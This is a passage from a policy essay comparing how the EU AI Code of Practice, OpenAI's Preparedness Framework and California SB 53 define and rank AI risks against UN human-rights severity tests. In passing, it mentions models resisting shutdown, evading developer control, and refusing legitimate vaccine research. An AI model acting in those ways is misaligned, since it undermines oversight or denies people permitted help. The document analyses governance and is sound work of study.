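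CDT (2024) thought even this draft was too narrow on discrimination, and objected to the words "large-scale" and "illegal". It argued that advanced models already operate in many settings, so requiring large scale added little and might lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities, the people the right exists to protect. CDT also found it unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to these models, which would make it hard to judge what was "illegal".

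In December, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reduced the list to five by moving automated AI research into a category called loss of human oversight. The draft kept both words that CDT disliked and limited the discrimination category to bias from a model's own propensities, leaving out deliberate misuse. Its main example was the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions.

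The second draft is especially useful because it gives the considerations behind its list of risks. Some came from Article 3(65), including specificity to high-impact capabilities. Others concerned how fast the harm develops, whether it cascades, whether it is reversible, and whether a few people or events can cause it. The remaining three were practical: that major international frameworks recognise the risk, that providers can assess it at their own level, and that someone has already shown that at least parts of it can be assessed.

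The drafters therefore had the capability condition in mind when they included discrimination on the list. Three months later they took discrimination off, although Article 3(65) had not changed. They may have come to interpret the condition more strictly, or they may not have applied it carefully the first time. They had warned that the second draft was unfinished and that they might not have reached the parts they left unchanged. Either way, the answer was evidently not obvious from the statute.

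The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, March 2025) had the same four mandatory risks as the current Code. Signatories had to select another risk for further assessment only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The draft's appendix of other risks, reproduced by Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, covered nearly everything else in the Act's definition of systemic risk, including privacy, discrimination, sexual abuse imagery, critical infrastructure, financial stability and the environment.

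Under the text, signatories "shall" select any other risk that meets the conditions, but the company itself would decide whether a risk met them. Critics called these risks "optional", which oversimplified the text but fairly described how they expected companies to behave. Signatories also had to define at least one unacceptable level of risk for each of the four, but not for the others. CDT considered this safeguard crucial for fundamental rights, because defining an unacceptable level of discrimination risk could have obliged a company to hold back a model.

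The final text of July 2025 kept the same four risks but removed the appendix of other risks, moving its contents, with some changes, into the examples for screening. The capability condition became one of the three essential characteristics.

### The argument for a narrow list

The legal case against including discrimination, privacy and abuse imagery has four steps, one of which usually goes unstated:

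1. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. A risk that weaker models also pose is not specific to high-impact capabilities.
3. Weaker models also discriminate, leak personal data and produce abuse imagery.
4. Therefore, these risks are not systemic.

The first premise follows the wording of Article 3(65), and the people who led drafting of the Safety and Security chapter accept it. In a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they call specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

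The third premise is hard to dispute, and the critics' own examples support it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cite two problems that don't seem to need a frontier model: abuse material in LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train image models, and apps that "undress" people in photographs.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise, which the Code's own list suggests is too strong. Weaker models can also write malicious code and political propaganda. If that were enough to disqualify a risk, cyber offence and manipulation would be hard to justify including. The drafters included them by describing what advanced models add. For cyber offence, this is a large reduction in the skill an attacker needs or a large increase in the damage. For manipulation, it includes better persuasion over many turns of conversation, especially where people can't tell they are being influenced.

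One could describe discrimination in the same way, as bias too subtle for ordinary tests to catch or as a single model's bias repeated across thousands of recruitment products. CDT cites research, examined in a later section, in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The risk from repeated bias would come mostly from the model's reach, so the case for including it would still have to overcome the first premise. But whether a risk is "specific" clearly depends on how broadly someone describes it, and the drafters described some risks more narrowly than others.

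Article 3(65) mentions only capabilities, so a supporter of the short list could reasonably object that discrimination, such as marking down foreign names, is a propensity. But it is hard to exclude discrimination on this ground alone, because loss of control also involves propensity. A model that resists being shut down needs both the ability to resist and a tendency to do so, and the Code's description of loss of control mentions misalignment and power-seeking.

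### The practical reasons

Besides relying on the definition, the drafters wrote in the third draft, as CDT quotes it, that the other risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. This is partly an argument that some harms depend on how people use a model, which a later section discusses, and partly an argument against duplication. If an employer and its software supplier already have to check a recruitment tool for bias, a third check by the model's provider has to be worth its cost.

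Feasibility was another reason. In notes on the third draft, the drafters explained that they wanted to guide signatories while keeping risk identification "practical and feasible". After feedback, they had also stopped requiring formal risk levels for the other risks, where such levels "may not be appropriate". The likely reason is that levels are harder to define for those risks. A provider can describe a model that automates cyber-attacks at the level of a state's best hackers and decide never to release it without safeguards. It would find it much harder to say how much bias makes a model unacceptable, since probably every model has some.

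Company practice also mattered. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from digital rights and AI policy groups and individual experts, quotes an explainer in which the chairs say they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a type of safety framework that many companies already used. This is a serious consideration because companies can refuse to sign a voluntary code. A familiar framework also lets the AI Office compare companies' practices.

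Companies and others who commented on the third draft also objected to its demands. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that some provisions went beyond the Act and would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear added value. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, expressed concern in its *EU AI Act* comments about "the definition of risks outside of an established scientific consensus". The argument about resources supports keeping any list of risks short. Hugging Face's concern does not particularly support the four risks that the drafters chose, because researchers have documented bias and abuse imagery much better than loss of control.

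Discrimination also does well on the practical considerations in the second draft. The Hiroshima code mentions it, researchers have measured it in many models, and a provider can test for it by changing the names on otherwise identical applications. Feasibility may explain why the drafters did not demand a red line for discrimination, but not why they removed the duty to assess it. They must have based that decision mainly on the capability condition and on confidence in other laws.

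### The replies

The most authoritative objection came from people who had negotiated the Act. In late March 2025, the European Parliament's rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen, together with a representative of the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the Council. They argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models carry systemic risk with the question of which risks the providers of those models must assess. Capabilities and the reach criteria in Annex XIII help to answer the first question. In the negotiators' view, the Act's five interests had already settled the second, so the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess risks to fundamental rights as well as to the other four interests.

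The negotiators compared the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, which imposes duties on very large online platforms. Once a platform is large enough, its provider does not have to show that each kind of risk is significant before assessing it. The negotiators therefore saw no need to narrow the AI Act's risks further by severity or significance. They also argued that a code of practice should not change a choice that belonged to the legislature.

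Their account of the Act's structure is plausible and makes sense of Annex XIII. But the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" appear in the definition of systemic risk itself, as well as in the background to the rules on which models qualify. If capabilities mattered only for selecting models, those words would add little to the definition. The strict reading, however, leaves little reason to designate a model for its reach. The negotiators' recollection of what they intended deserves some weight, but a court would have to interpret the text that Parliament and the Council adopted, and a letter written after adoption can't amend it.

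CDT also argued from the duty to report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. On the narrow reading, a provider might have to report that its model had caused illegal discrimination even though it had never had to assess whether that could happen. That would be a strange way to design a safety law, though not strictly a contradiction, since a legislature may want to hear about harms that it doesn't require companies to look for. The reporting duty suggests that the legislators expected these providers to pay attention to rights.

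The joint letter also challenged the use of company frameworks as a model. It said that only one of the frameworks mentioned in the chairs' explainer set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse content meaningfully, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. If drafters base mandatory categories on what companies already assess, they will reproduce the companies' omissions. The letter also warned that the chairs were under heavy pressure to weaken the Code so that more companies would sign. This pressure is a plausible explanation for the drafters' decisions, but the letter offers little direct evidence for it, and the drafters also had legal reasons.

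CDT gave a more detailed answer on other laws, pointing out that a product built on a powerful model may be neither high-risk nor subject to transparency duties, in which case the Act's rules on AI systems add no protection. The maker of a high-risk product only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by supplying technical information, and it may be unable to change the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. The Digital Markets Act covers designated "gatekeepers" and requires no such assessment. The GDPR applies to personal data, but European data protection authorities decide case by case whether a model falls under it.

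This shows convincingly that the other laws leave gaps, which undermines the claim that someone else is already dealing with these risks. A mandatory category in the Code may still not be the best way to fill those gaps, because the legislature could instead amend the rules on high-risk products or require providers to give product makers more information. The drafters can defend a short list better by relying on the definition than by pointing to other laws.

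### What the final text settled

The final Code specifies four risks that signatories must assess in full. It also gives rights-related harms a somewhat stronger position than they had in the third draft, published in March. People who signed the joint letter had complained that the third draft let providers select risks instead of investigating them. The final version requires a signatory to look for candidate risks among all five types before it decides which are systemic. A company that never considered discrimination would not be following Measure 2.1, but one that considered it briefly and decided in good faith that it was not specific to high-impact capabilities probably would be.

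The Code's drafters copied the word "specific" from the Act into the essential characteristics without defining it, so a signatory can choose the strict reading or the looser one. Under a recital on interpretation, signatories should resolve doubts about the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the definition in Article 3(65). But that definition contains the disputed wording. Under another recital, which invokes the precautionary principle, signatories should take account of how quickly models are spreading and improving. This favours a fuller assessment of harms that grow with use, but it doesn't remove the capability condition.

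The Code also could not have decided what the Act means for everyone. The AI Office noted in the second draft that all providers, including those that don't sign, need a uniform interpretation of systemic risk, and suggested that the criteria and list of risks might eventually belong in its own guidelines. The chairs also asked the Commission to confirm the narrow reading, which implies that they did not think their text had settled the matter. Just before enforcement began, the Commission published a summary that listed threats to fundamental rights among the dangers providers must deal with. This suggests a broader reading, though a press summary is not a legal interpretation.

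The AI Office could change the position of signatories fairly simply, without altering the list of four risks. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance, and Measure 2.1 requires them to take account of relevant information from the Office when they compile their candidate risks. If the Office explained that a model's bias can be specific to high-impact capabilities when those capabilities make the bias harder to detect, signatories would have to consider that explanation the next time they screened a model.

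## Criteria behind hazard lists compared with the human rights tests

The Code's four specified risks form a hazard list, which defines each risk by a dangerous event or capability instead of by the right that people lose. An assessor who uses the criteria behind such a list will often agree with one who uses the UN tests. Both would include an engineered pandemic and leave out a chatbot that gets train times wrong. They disagree mostly about harms that ruin a few lives and harms that affect a great many people slightly.

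The table pairs the characteristics that Samwald and colleagues list in the Code's appendix with the nearest human rights test, where there is one.

| The Code | UN Guiding Principles | Would both select the same harms? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the Union market | Scale | Only if the harm is large in total as well as grave for each person |
| Reach, and spread along the value chain | Scope | Often, but the people harmed may not be the model's users |
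| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Irremediability | Usually, unless society recovers and the victim does not, or the other way round |
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | None | No, because severity does not depend on which model caused the harm |
| High velocity | None, though delay counts if it makes a remedy harder | Sometimes |
| Compounding or cascading | None | Yes, if the assessor includes the later harms in scale and scope |
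| Asymmetric impact | None | No, because severity does not depend on how few people caused the harm |
| None | Grave harm to a few people is enough | No |
| None | Vulnerability of the people affected | No |
| None | Remedy for the victim | No |

### Market impact and gravity

Scale is how badly an individual is harmed, whereas impact on the Union market is added up across everyone affected, so it can be significant even if nobody is badly hurt. If a model helped thieves take €2 from each of 200 million bank accounts, the loss of €400 million and the alarm at the banks would probably be significant for the market, though each customer would have lost very little. If a model helped violent men find a dozen women who had fled from them, some of the women might die, but the market would not change.

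The danger to the women is relevant under the Code because the impact may come from harm to safety or fundamental rights. But the harm must still have a significant impact on the market of the whole Union, and danger to twelve people seems unlikely to do so. Both criteria cover harms that are grave and widespread, such as a long failure of the power grid.

Non-consensual intimate images are a harder case. In its comments on the first draft of the Code, CDT Europe cited research on the serious mental and physical effects of this abuse, whose victims are mostly women and girls. The harm consists of many separate cases, each grave for one person. CDT Europe also pointed out that the Digital Services Act names gender-based violence as a systemic risk for very large platforms. EU legislators have therefore already classed a harm that often affects victims one at a time as systemic.

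### Users and victims

Reach depends on how many people and businesses use a model, while scope depends on how many people it harms, and those people may not be its users. A welfare ministry that runs three million claims through a model is one business user, but the model could harm many claimants who may never learn that it exists. By contrast, a translation app with 50 million users might seriously mislead only a handful of them.

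A single terrorist who gets a model's help with a pathogen could kill thousands. The Code lists this kind of "asymmetric impact" only as a contributing characteristic. The essential characteristic, spread along the value chain, fits the terrorist less well, because one person with one account doesn't need a chain of products. It could reasonably be read to cover this case, since every product built on the model gives an attacker another way to reach the dangerous capability, but an equally generous reading would include many of the harms that the drafters left off the list.

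### Repairing the damage and restoring the victim

Under the Code, a risk is hard to reverse if it creates "persistent changes" that are permanent or that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remediate. The human rights test of irremediability considers whether the victims can be restored to their earlier situation, but the two criteria usually give the same result. For example, a death meets both, and so does the leak of a medical record that thousands of strangers have copied, because neither can be undone.

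The Code's criterion and the irremediability test can give different results when a society and a victim recover at different speeds. A cyber-attack that wiped a country's land registry might take five years and a great deal of money to repair. If the government let everyone stay in their homes and honoured their titles afterwards, the owners would end up roughly where they started. The attack would meet the Code's criterion but score low on irremediability. If a court relied on a faulty machine translation and sent an innocent man to prison for six years, the state could release him in an afternoon and society would carry on as before, but he could not get the six years back.

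The Code also lists risks to the environment and "non-human welfare" among its examples of risks to consider. An assessor using the UN tests would count environmental damage only through its effects on human rights, and would not count the suffering of farm animals.

### Criteria with no human rights counterpart

The speed of a harm makes little difference to how grave it is for the victim, so a poisoning that takes a month to kill is no less grave than one that takes an hour. But a provider has more time to react to the slow one after release, so testing beforehand matters more for the fast one. Similarly, an attack that needs only one person is no worse for its victims than one that needs fifty, but it is easier to carry out, which affects its likelihood rather than its severity. Cascading effects are easier to fit into the UN tests. If a power cut would foreseeably stop the water pumps,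 the assessor can count everyone who loses their water.

The hazard-list criteria and the human rights tests differ most on capability-specificity. Under the UNGPs, a company is responsible for its own impacts even if other companies cause the same ones. A factory that dumps solvent in a river is still responsible for it if the factory next door does the same. But on the strict reading of the AI Act, a provider may leave a risk unassessed because cheaper models also pose it.

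The best defence of the condition is that testers probably learn more by checking whether a new model can do something no earlier model could than by confirming a familiar fault. But a familiar fault can still do serious harm, even if testers learn less from checking for it. The condition may also exclude fewer risks than its supporters assume. CDT Europe cited research in which models memorised significantly more of their training data as their capacity increased. Because that data can include personal information, some privacy risks may grow as models' capacity does.

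### What the hazard criteria leave out

The new food ingredient that would kill the twelve people with a rare disorder shows a gap in the Code's criteria. Their deaths would have little market impact and little spread, and would involve high-impact capabilities only if an advanced model had somehow designed the ingredient.

The Code has a weak equivalent to vulnerability in the human rights tests. Its sources of risk include the "vulnerability of the specific environment" that a model may affect, such as the social environment. A signatory could use this to look more closely at a model that aid agencies use in refugee camps. But the Code treats vulnerability as a reason to expect harm, whereas the UN human rights office also treats it as a reason the same act may hurt one person more than another.

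The Code deals with remedy mainly after something has gone wrong. Its glossary defines a serious incident as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The characteristics that signatories use to select risks do not include whether victims could obtain a remedy. Someone using the UN tests would consider this from the start, for example when job applicants never learn why they were rejected.

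### Counting people or counting the share of a group

CDT Europe's objection to the word "large-scale" in the first draft's discrimination category exposed a problem with counting victims. A small group can never include many victims, however severely a model discriminates against it.

A public employment office might use a model to choose which of two million jobseekers to put forward for vacancies. One fault could drop 1 in 500 of them at random, or 4,000 people. Another could drop three quarters of the 2,000 jobseekers from a small ethnic community, or 1,500 people. The first fault harms more people, but a member of the community is 375 times as likely to be dropped by the second fault as a jobseeker is by the first (75 per cent compared with 0.2 per cent).

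An assessor who applied only the UNGPs' scope test would also put the random fault first, but severity under the UNGPs also depends on scale and irremediability. Someone whom the random fault drops may well have better luck next month, while a member of the community will meet the same fault wherever an employer uses the model. That makes the harm to each member graver and harder to repair, so this fault can be severe on scale or irremediability even though it affects few people.

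That account still omits the loss of support within a community. When most of a community loses work at once, the relatives and neighbours who would normally help are out of work too. An assessor would notice this if they measured the share of the group affected, but would probably miss it if they looked at each person separately or only at the total number affected.

Shares also have weaknesses. A fault that harms 5 per cent of the women in a country of 60 million reaches about 1.5 million people, but on share alone it would rank far below the 1,500 jobseekers. Anyone can also get a share of 100 per cent by defining the group narrowly enough. It therefore seems sensible to count scope as high if either the number or the share is high, and to choose the groups before seeing the results. Anti-discrimination law supplies a starting list of groups, though CDT Europe notes that equality bodies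 in the EU have looked at further grounds, such as socio-economic status and health.

Small groups are fairly easy to test for. In a test that changes only the names on applications, researchers write the applications themselves, so they can produce 10,000 for a community of 2,000. Knowing which communities to include is harder.

CDT Europe proposed dropping the size requirement and creating a category for bias in any highly consequential decision, modelled on the data protection rules for automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In UN terms, this replaces scope with scale. The category would cover both of the employment office's faults, as well as bias in decisions about loans, school places, insurance and bail, so assessing it would take a lot of work.

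The drafters later removed discrimination from the main list, but similar wording remains in the final Code's category of harmful manipulation, which covers targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". If a campaign frightened a minority of 3,000 people away from the polls, a signatory could argue that this group was not a large population.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Other hazard lists rest on other criteria, and some of them are closer to the UN tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules for dealing with the most serious risks. OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category", which it tests at each covered release, if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

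- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021, without frontier AI.
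- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

The tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

A harm can count as severe by meeting just one of the UN tests. OpenAI requires both grave injury and thousands of victims, unless the economic damage is enormous. The harm must also be either rapid or irremediable. Nearly every outcome that OpenAI tracks would therefore be severe under the UNGPs, but many severe human rights harms would fall far short of its threshold. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

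Bias in hiring is a useful test of the five criteria. It is plausible, measurable and arguably net new, since no human recruiter could apply the same prejudice to millions of applications at almost no cost. But it does not cause deaths, and its economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars only if a great many lost wages were added together. It also builds up slowly, and employers can stop using the model. OpenAI's "irremediable" differs from the UN term here, because withdrawing the model prevents further harm but does nothing for the people employers have already turned away.

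The measurability criterion can keep a very grave risk off the main list. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a lower tier, called Research Categories, because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, though it says nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe. This is a sensible way to plan tests, but readers can't treat the tracked list as a ranking of harms. The list also includes AI self-improvement, which doesn't injure anyone directly. OpenAI worries that research could accelerate until people can no longer oversee it, and an assessor using the UN tests would have to trace several more steps to identify a victim.

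OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. A critic replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a response from society does not excuse the company from doing its part. This seems right, because how serious a harm is does not depend on who is best placed to reduce it. But the reply does not address OpenAI's other reason, that persuasion did not meet the threshold for severe harm.

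Manipulation returned to OpenAI's list of risks through the Code, which OpenAI has signed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, lists all four of the Code's specified risks. But OpenAI says in it that the company currently estimates severity and probability for only three of them. Its approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached the highest thresholds. OpenAI was still using those thresholds in September, when its *Safety overview* (2026)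 rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

### California's numerical thresholds

California put numbers into law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

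- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that was a cyberattack, or that would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A harm must therefore be both large enough and of the right kind. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, contrasts this focus on catastrophe with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and privacy. Some deadly risks fall outside the definition too. If criminals directed a model step by step in an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients died, the model would have had human oversight, so on a plain reading the attack would not qualify. It could well qualify as cyber offence under the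 Code, which covers help for attackers. The single-incident rule would also exclude 200 deaths that each happened in a separate incident.

The figure of 50 is a political choice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier text, apparently of the same bill, with a threshold of more than 100 people. By September 2025, the committee was describing the lower figure. A danger that might kill 70 people was presumably outside the earlier definition and inside the later one, although the harm to those people would be the same. OpenAI's own framework starts at thousands. A number is more useful than a word like "severe" in one respect, because a company and a regulator can at least argue about the same thing. But nothing in the UNGPs justifies choosing 50 over 20 or 500.

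Financial loss alone can meet both definitions. An attack that destroyed $1.2 billion of a company's equipment could count as a catastrophic risk in California even if insurers covered the whole loss and nobody went without heat, wages or medicine. Under the UNGPs, the loss would matter only to the extent that it affected people's rights.

The statute also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. An assessor applying the UNGPs could not make that exception, because an impact on someone's rights counts even if national law permits it. Another exclusion covers information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This resembles OpenAI's "net new" test and the Code's capability condition, but each uses a different baseline. California compares a model's information with what people can find without foundation models,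 and OpenAI compares outcomes with the tools of about 2021. Neither of these baselines rises when other AI models improve, but the Code's baseline does under the strict reading. The same risk could therefore stay on the American lists and drop off the European one after other models matched the capability.

OpenAI combines the two legal systems in one definition of systemic risk, which includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The EU definition has no such thresholds, and California also counts serious injuries. OpenAI's definition "includes" these risks and so may cover others, but a reader could easily conclude that an incident that paralyses 80 people falls below the threshold. California's definition may also be slow to change. From 2027, a state department must review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but the definitions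 it must review do not include catastrophic risk.

### Lists that start from rights

The UN B-Tech Project's *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI* uses human rights as its categories and explores how companies and users put them at risk when they develop, deploy and use generative AI. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* gives the reasons for this approach: it directs attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality, and provides agreed norms and a shared language for assessing them.

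Hazards and rights don't match one to one. A cyber-attack on a hospital is a single hazard under the Code, but it can affect several rights. If it shuts down the intensive care unit, it affects the right to life. If it forces the hospital to cancel operations, it affects the right to health. If the attackers publish psychiatric records, they violate the patients' right to privacy, and if an employer reads those records and withdraws a job offer, the patient's right to work is affected too. The deaths may be few but irreversible, while the leak may affect 200,000 people less gravely, so a single severity rating for the attack would hide these differences.

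A signatory could assess all four specified risks in full and still know little about how its model affects privacy. A model can repeat a private address that it memorised in training, help a thief break into a database, help police search everyone's messages, or produce a fake nude of a schoolgirl. Of these, only the break-in resembles any of the specified risks.

However, a list of rights is harder to test models against than a list of hazards. A laboratory can measure whether a model finds flaws in hospital software, but it can't test for "the right to health" until someone has worked out which events would threaten that right. The Code's examples for screening mix the two approaches, listing non-discrimination and privacy alongside major accidents.

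Starting from rights also makes it easier to notice harm that safeguards cause. CDT Europe warned that measures against CBRN risks could obstruct legitimate science, because the analysis behind a vaccine can look much like the analysis behind a weapon. If a model refuses to help a vaccine researcher, a company that follows a hazard list may record the refusal as a success, while one that follows a list of rights should also consider the refusal's effects on freedom of expression and, if the vaccine is late, on people's health.

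## Severity against likelihood

The comparisons so far have mostly left out likelihood, which is the probability that a harm will occur over a stated period and number of uses. Some harms are already happening, and others may never happen. The number of uses matters a great deal for AI models. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in ten million, a single user can mostly ignore the risk. But if people hold a hundred million conversations with it every day, it will give such advice about ten times a day.

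### Likelihood in the UNGPs

Principle 24, which Global NAPs reproduces, tells companies to begin with the most severe impacts and does not mention probability. The United Nations guide notes that traditional risk assessment considers both the consequences of an event and its probability, but says that for human rights risks "severity is the predominant factor". In some circumstances, probability may help a company decide the order in which to deal with harms that have not happened yet.

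Under the guide, a company cannot give a severe harm lower priority only because it is unlikely. It must also consider whether it could repair the harm afterwards. Suppose a firm's payroll program has a 1 in 1,000 chance this year of paying 4,000 people a week late, and its gas alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing while four people are in the boiler room. The firm could reasonably put off fixing the payroll program, because it could pay everyone later and cover their bank charges, but the low chance of failure would not be enough to justify putting off the alarm.

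The guide is not entirely consistent about how much probability counts. Its checklist asks whether a company's systems make a severe potential impact a priority "regardless of its probability", which seems to leave no role for likelihood. The two passages are compatible if a company ranks harms by severity first and uses likelihood to order those of similar severity. But the guide sets no minimum probability. A workable rule needs some threshold of plausibility, because a company can imagine a chain of events by which almost any product kills thousands of people.

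### Likelihood in the AI Act

The Act's definition of risk, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers both probability and severity, but gives neither priority and includes no rule for combining them. One simple method is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. The table does this for two invented risks.

| | Chance this year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Rank by expected deaths | Rank by severity |
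|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's error causes an industrial disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| A model recommends wrong drug doses | 9 in 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Both risks involve deaths, so they are equal in scale and irremediability, but the disaster is worse in scope. A company that ranks risks by severity therefore starts with the disaster, while one that multiplies severity by likelihood starts with the drug doses, which have 18 times as many expected deaths.

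The second company's ranking depends on the chance of a disaster, which is probably the figure it knows least about. If that chance were 1 in 500, the expected deaths would rise to 10 and the disaster would come first under both rules. A team that cannot tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 500 therefore cannot use multiplication to decide which risk is larger. Ranking by severity avoids this problem, but it ignores even good evidence about likelihood. If the company had such evidence that the chance was 1 in 10,000, it could expect to save more lives by fixing the drug doses first.

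### CDT Europe's argument from evidence

In December 2024, CDT Europe used the Act's definition of risk to criticise the first draft of the Code. It agreed that the drafters should consider both likelihood and severity, but thought they had put too much weight on how bad a catastrophe could be and too little on whether there was evidence that it would happen.

Cyber offence and CBRN were at the top of the draft list. CDT Europe saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models posed a significant marginal risk in these areas, meaning a risk beyond that already posed by existing technologies. It described loss of control as "fuzzily conceptualised". Discrimination came last, although researchers had documented it in existing models, and the list omitted privacy and sexual abuse imagery. CDT Europe called this prioritisation "backwards". It asked the drafters to weigh probability and severity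 explicitly, and either to order the list from least to most speculative or to state that the order was random.

For discrimination, CDT Europe cited studies of prejudice against speakers of a dialect, race-based medical answers, and race and gender bias in hiring. For privacy, it cited research in which image models reproduced their training data. To support its claim that evidence on catastrophic risks is lacking, it relied mainly on two publications from 2024, a survey by Kapoor and colleagues and a report by a US government agency. Both focused on models that anyone can download, a narrower subject than the most advanced models in general. Several generations of models have been released since.

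Someone who ranks risks by severity can't simply adopt CDT Europe's argument, because it is mostly about likelihood. An engineered pandemic would rank at or near the top on all three UN tests, because it would kill people, could reach millions, and its deaths would be irreversible. A cyber-attack that shut down hospitals across a country would also rank very high, as would a permanent loss of control over a powerful AI system. A campaigner who uses the UNGPs to argue that discrimination belongs on the list therefore has to accept that these risks belong there too, even where the evidence for them is limited.

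Discrimination stays on the list when risks are ranked by severity, because it can count as severe by meeting just one test, and systematic discrimination is among the gross abuses that companies should always prioritise. The UNGPs therefore give much stronger support to CDT Europe's complaint that the list was too short than to its complaint about the order.

### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

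The best reply to CDT Europe is that good evidence about a catastrophe may arrive too late to be useful. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, warned in its *Preliminary Report*, which the UN published in July 2026, that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may get clear evidence only after the chance to act has passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, calls this the "evidence dilemma". It points out that acting early also has a drawback, because governments may entrench measures that don't work.

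*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to AI developers. It advises developers not to ignore a scenario merely because they cannot yet measure its probability or consequences, especially if it could be catastrophic. It also notes that a low short-term probability can build up over time. For example, if each of ten companies independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 years would be about 18 per cent.

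Another reason not to take much comfort from missing evidence about biological weapons is that the risk is hard to study openly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a realistic study of how much AI helps people make such weapons could break national security laws or international treaties, and publishing the results could be dangerous. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. Researchers therefore often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Clear public evidence would probably have been scarce in 2024 whether the danger was large or small, so CDT Europe's readers could infer little from its absence about the likelihood of an attack.

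A provider that takes a precautionary approach still has to decide how much to spend on an unlikely catastrophe, and which of the many imaginable ones to test for. Precaution also applies to slow harms as well as sudden disasters. Barrett and colleagues included correlated bias across large numbers of people among the factors that could have catastrophic consequences for society. If one model kept a minority out of work across a continent, regulators might not have clear evidence until members of that minority had lost years of their careers. Someone who favours precaution for pandemics should therefore also want providers to look for that kind of bias before release.

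### Limited resources and harms that have already happened

CDT Europe argues that money spent on speculative risks is not available for documented ones, and it was particularly concerned about small companies and open-source projects. This is a real cost, but the chapter's drafters expected few providers to have these duties, and most of those would presumably be large. Dropping CBRN would also free up money more than useful staff, because specialists are hard to move between risks. A virologist, for example, would be little help in testing recruitment software.

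The argument about marginal risk also applies to discrimination. Recruiters rejected applicants with foreign names long before language models existed. If a provider may discount biological misuse because textbooks already contain much of the information, it could also discount bias because employers were already biased. CDT Europe could reply that a model repeats the same bias across many employers, which a single recruiter cannot do. That is a good reply, but it is also a claim about marginal risk, so it needs evidence just as a claim about pathogens does.

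A stronger argument for documented harms is that they have already happened, so their likelihood is one. If a model has caused employers to turn away 3,000 qualified applicants, that harm's place in the ranking depends entirely on its severity. The UN guide calls this an actual impact, which a company has to remedy if it caused or contributed to it, while a potential impact calls for prevention or mitigation.

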